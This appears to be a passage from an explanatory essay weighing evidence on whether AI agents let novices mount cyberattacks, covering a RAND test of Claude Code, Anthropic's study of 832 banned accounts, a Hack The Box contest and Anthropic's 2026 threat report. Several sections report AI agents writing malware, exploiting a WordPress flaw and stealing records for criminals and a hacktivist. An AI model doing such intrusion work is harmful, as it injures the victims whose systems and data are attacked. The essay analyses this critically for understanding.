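In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up that makes the trial's results look dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets Claude write and run commands on a computer by itself. Running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and stepped in only a little, to deal with frozen processes.

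In at least one attempt, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

The follow-up measured what an agent can do, not how much it helps a person. It had no novice participants and no control group, and the people using the agent were researchers who knew the challenges well. A beginner might struggle to install Claude Code or fail to realise that it had gone wrong.

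But the earlier trial provides a rough comparison. Almost everyone in it failed the harder challenges, so a beginner without an agent had almost no chance of success. A beginner who can install Claude Code and type a simple request may now have a high chance. Only a new trial with real beginners could show how high, but beginners no longer need to understand each step to complete it.

An agent can also narrow the skill gap in a different way from a chatbot, because it carries out the work itself. Participants in the trial still had to understand the chatbot's advice and act on it, which is easier with a technical background. If a beginner and an expert give an agent the same instruction and get the same result, the gap between them on that task disappears, even though the beginner has learned nothing. Anthropic similarly described the UK ransomware seller's skill as outsourced.

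The challenges were easier than many real attacks because nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, and they note that AI may be helping defenders too. They still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Agents have kept improving since then. In December 2026, two OpenAI models completed the AI Security Institute's hardest test, a simulated network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

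### What 832 banned accounts show

Trials use volunteers and practice systems, but Anthropic has data on people who tried to misuse Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

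Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks, as the March 2025 actors had. Of them, 67.3% used it to write malware, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (going from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in).

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as a sign that AI can now do technical work for people who lack the skill.

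That may be true, but the numbers count the techniques people used Claude for, not the techniques they had mastered. An expert who already has a good tool for stealing passwords has no reason to ask Claude for one, so that technique may not appear in the expert's total. A beginner needs help with more techniques, which can raise the beginner's total. The count also doesn't measure how well any of the techniques worked.

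Guru and colleagues also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. It combines the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed to the harm they intended, and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic adds these factors, whereas traditional formulas multiply such factors, which makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero.

Suppose each part is worth about a third of the total, a weighting invented for this example. A person with clear criminal intent gets 25 points for the threat they pose and 30 for the working malware that Claude helped them write. Investigators know of no victim, so they give zero for impact. The parts add up to 55, whereas multiplying them would give zero. Anthropic prefers the higher score because it is trying to find dangerous users before they attack anyone. With addition, someone like the March 2025 novice could get a high score without infecting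 a computer.

The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. According to Guru and colleagues, the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will work, so the rise does not mean that more attacks succeeded.

Better detection could also account for some of the rise, as they acknowledge. Suppose Anthropic bans 100 low-risk and 50 higher-risk users in the first half of a year, so a third are higher risk. It then improves its tools for spotting the most dangerous activity and bans 100 low-risk and 125 higher-risk users in the second half. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, even if users' behaviour has not changed.

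Some evidence suggests that behaviour did change. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a network, which usually implies that the attacker already has access, rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude during live operations. Better detection might also have contributed to these changes, but they fit what RAND found about agents.

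Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28). We would expect this if AI lets beginners do dangerous things, but also if Anthropic's investigators often misjudge skill, which is hard to assess from conversations.

The choice of accounts probably makes beginners look more capable than they are. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques involved, which would probably exclude beginners who gave up after a few failed requests but include those who persisted and got a lot of help. Outsiders can't check how many beginners were left out this way, and Anthropic both chose the accounts and designed the score. The study also has no comparison group of attackers without AI, so it cannot measure uplift.

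### A hacking contest in which strong teams gained speed

Evidence from competitive hacking seems to contradict skill levelling. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026), a trade-press article from March 2026, reported that AI brought large productivity gains to experienced teams and weaker results to less skilled ones. The data came from a three-day online contest that the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025.

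The organiser's own figures are more mixed. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. The strongest teams gained most in speed, while weaker teams gained most in the share of challenges they solved.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
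|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

For someone trying to break into a system, solving the challenge at all usually matters more than solving it quickly. On that measure, the contest supports skill levelling, as did the trial's easiest chain. The best human team did not need AI help to solve all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

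The AI teams' advantage in total challenges solved was smaller than the 3.2 figure suggests. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so a challenge that hardly any human team solved can have a big effect on the average. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge, and 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve another. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, which average 3.25, but the AI teams have solved only about 1.6 times as many challenges per team. In the real contest, among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams had a solve rate of 27% and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

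The speed figures also conflict. Hack The Box used median times and found AI teams 43% faster overall, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. A few extremely slow AI teams might explain the difference, since they would raise the average without changing the median much. Mitchell reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

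Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison but does not say that it assigned teams at random. Teams that entered with AI agents may have been more motivated or more technical from the start, and that alone could have helped them solve more challenges.

It also sorted teams by their final ranking, which is a poor measure of experience. A team of beginners with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5% and count as elite, while a team of experts who joined for an hour could finish near the bottom. The contest results therefore don't show how much beginners gained from AI. With only 120 AI teams, the top 5% may also be as few as six teams.

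Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that AI agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams in the company's 2026 competition for businesses. The company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents caused the strong results, since good teams may have adopted agents sooner.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

In September 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim than it had in March 2025, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argued that a hacktivist, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

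These examples are better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill. The hacktivist, a French speaker working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and put tens of millions of stolen records into a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement. Anthropic had reported nothing comparable for the March 2025 novice. But the hacktivist also built a custom scanner and used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Anthropic doesn't say what this person could do before using AI, so they may already have been a strong programmer.

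Other actors in the report were not beginners. Two operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company.

The suspected ShinyHunters criminals come closest to supporting the claim. Anthropic writes that they often gave an agent a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from, but they knew which data was worth stealing and how to make money from it. Across the operations in the report, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

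Anthropic also acknowledges that the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and flaws that the victims had not patched. They were sophisticated mostly because of their speed and the number of victims. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

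The best support for Anthropic's claim comes from RAND's follow-up, in which an agent needed almost no expert guidance to break into undefended practice systems. The chatbots in RAND's earlier trial did not enable novices to do this, and the claim would have been much too strong for the models of March 2025. It is plausible for the agents of 2026 when the target has known flaws and nobody is monitoring it. Neither study tested whether a beginner could get past an active defender or make money from a break-in.
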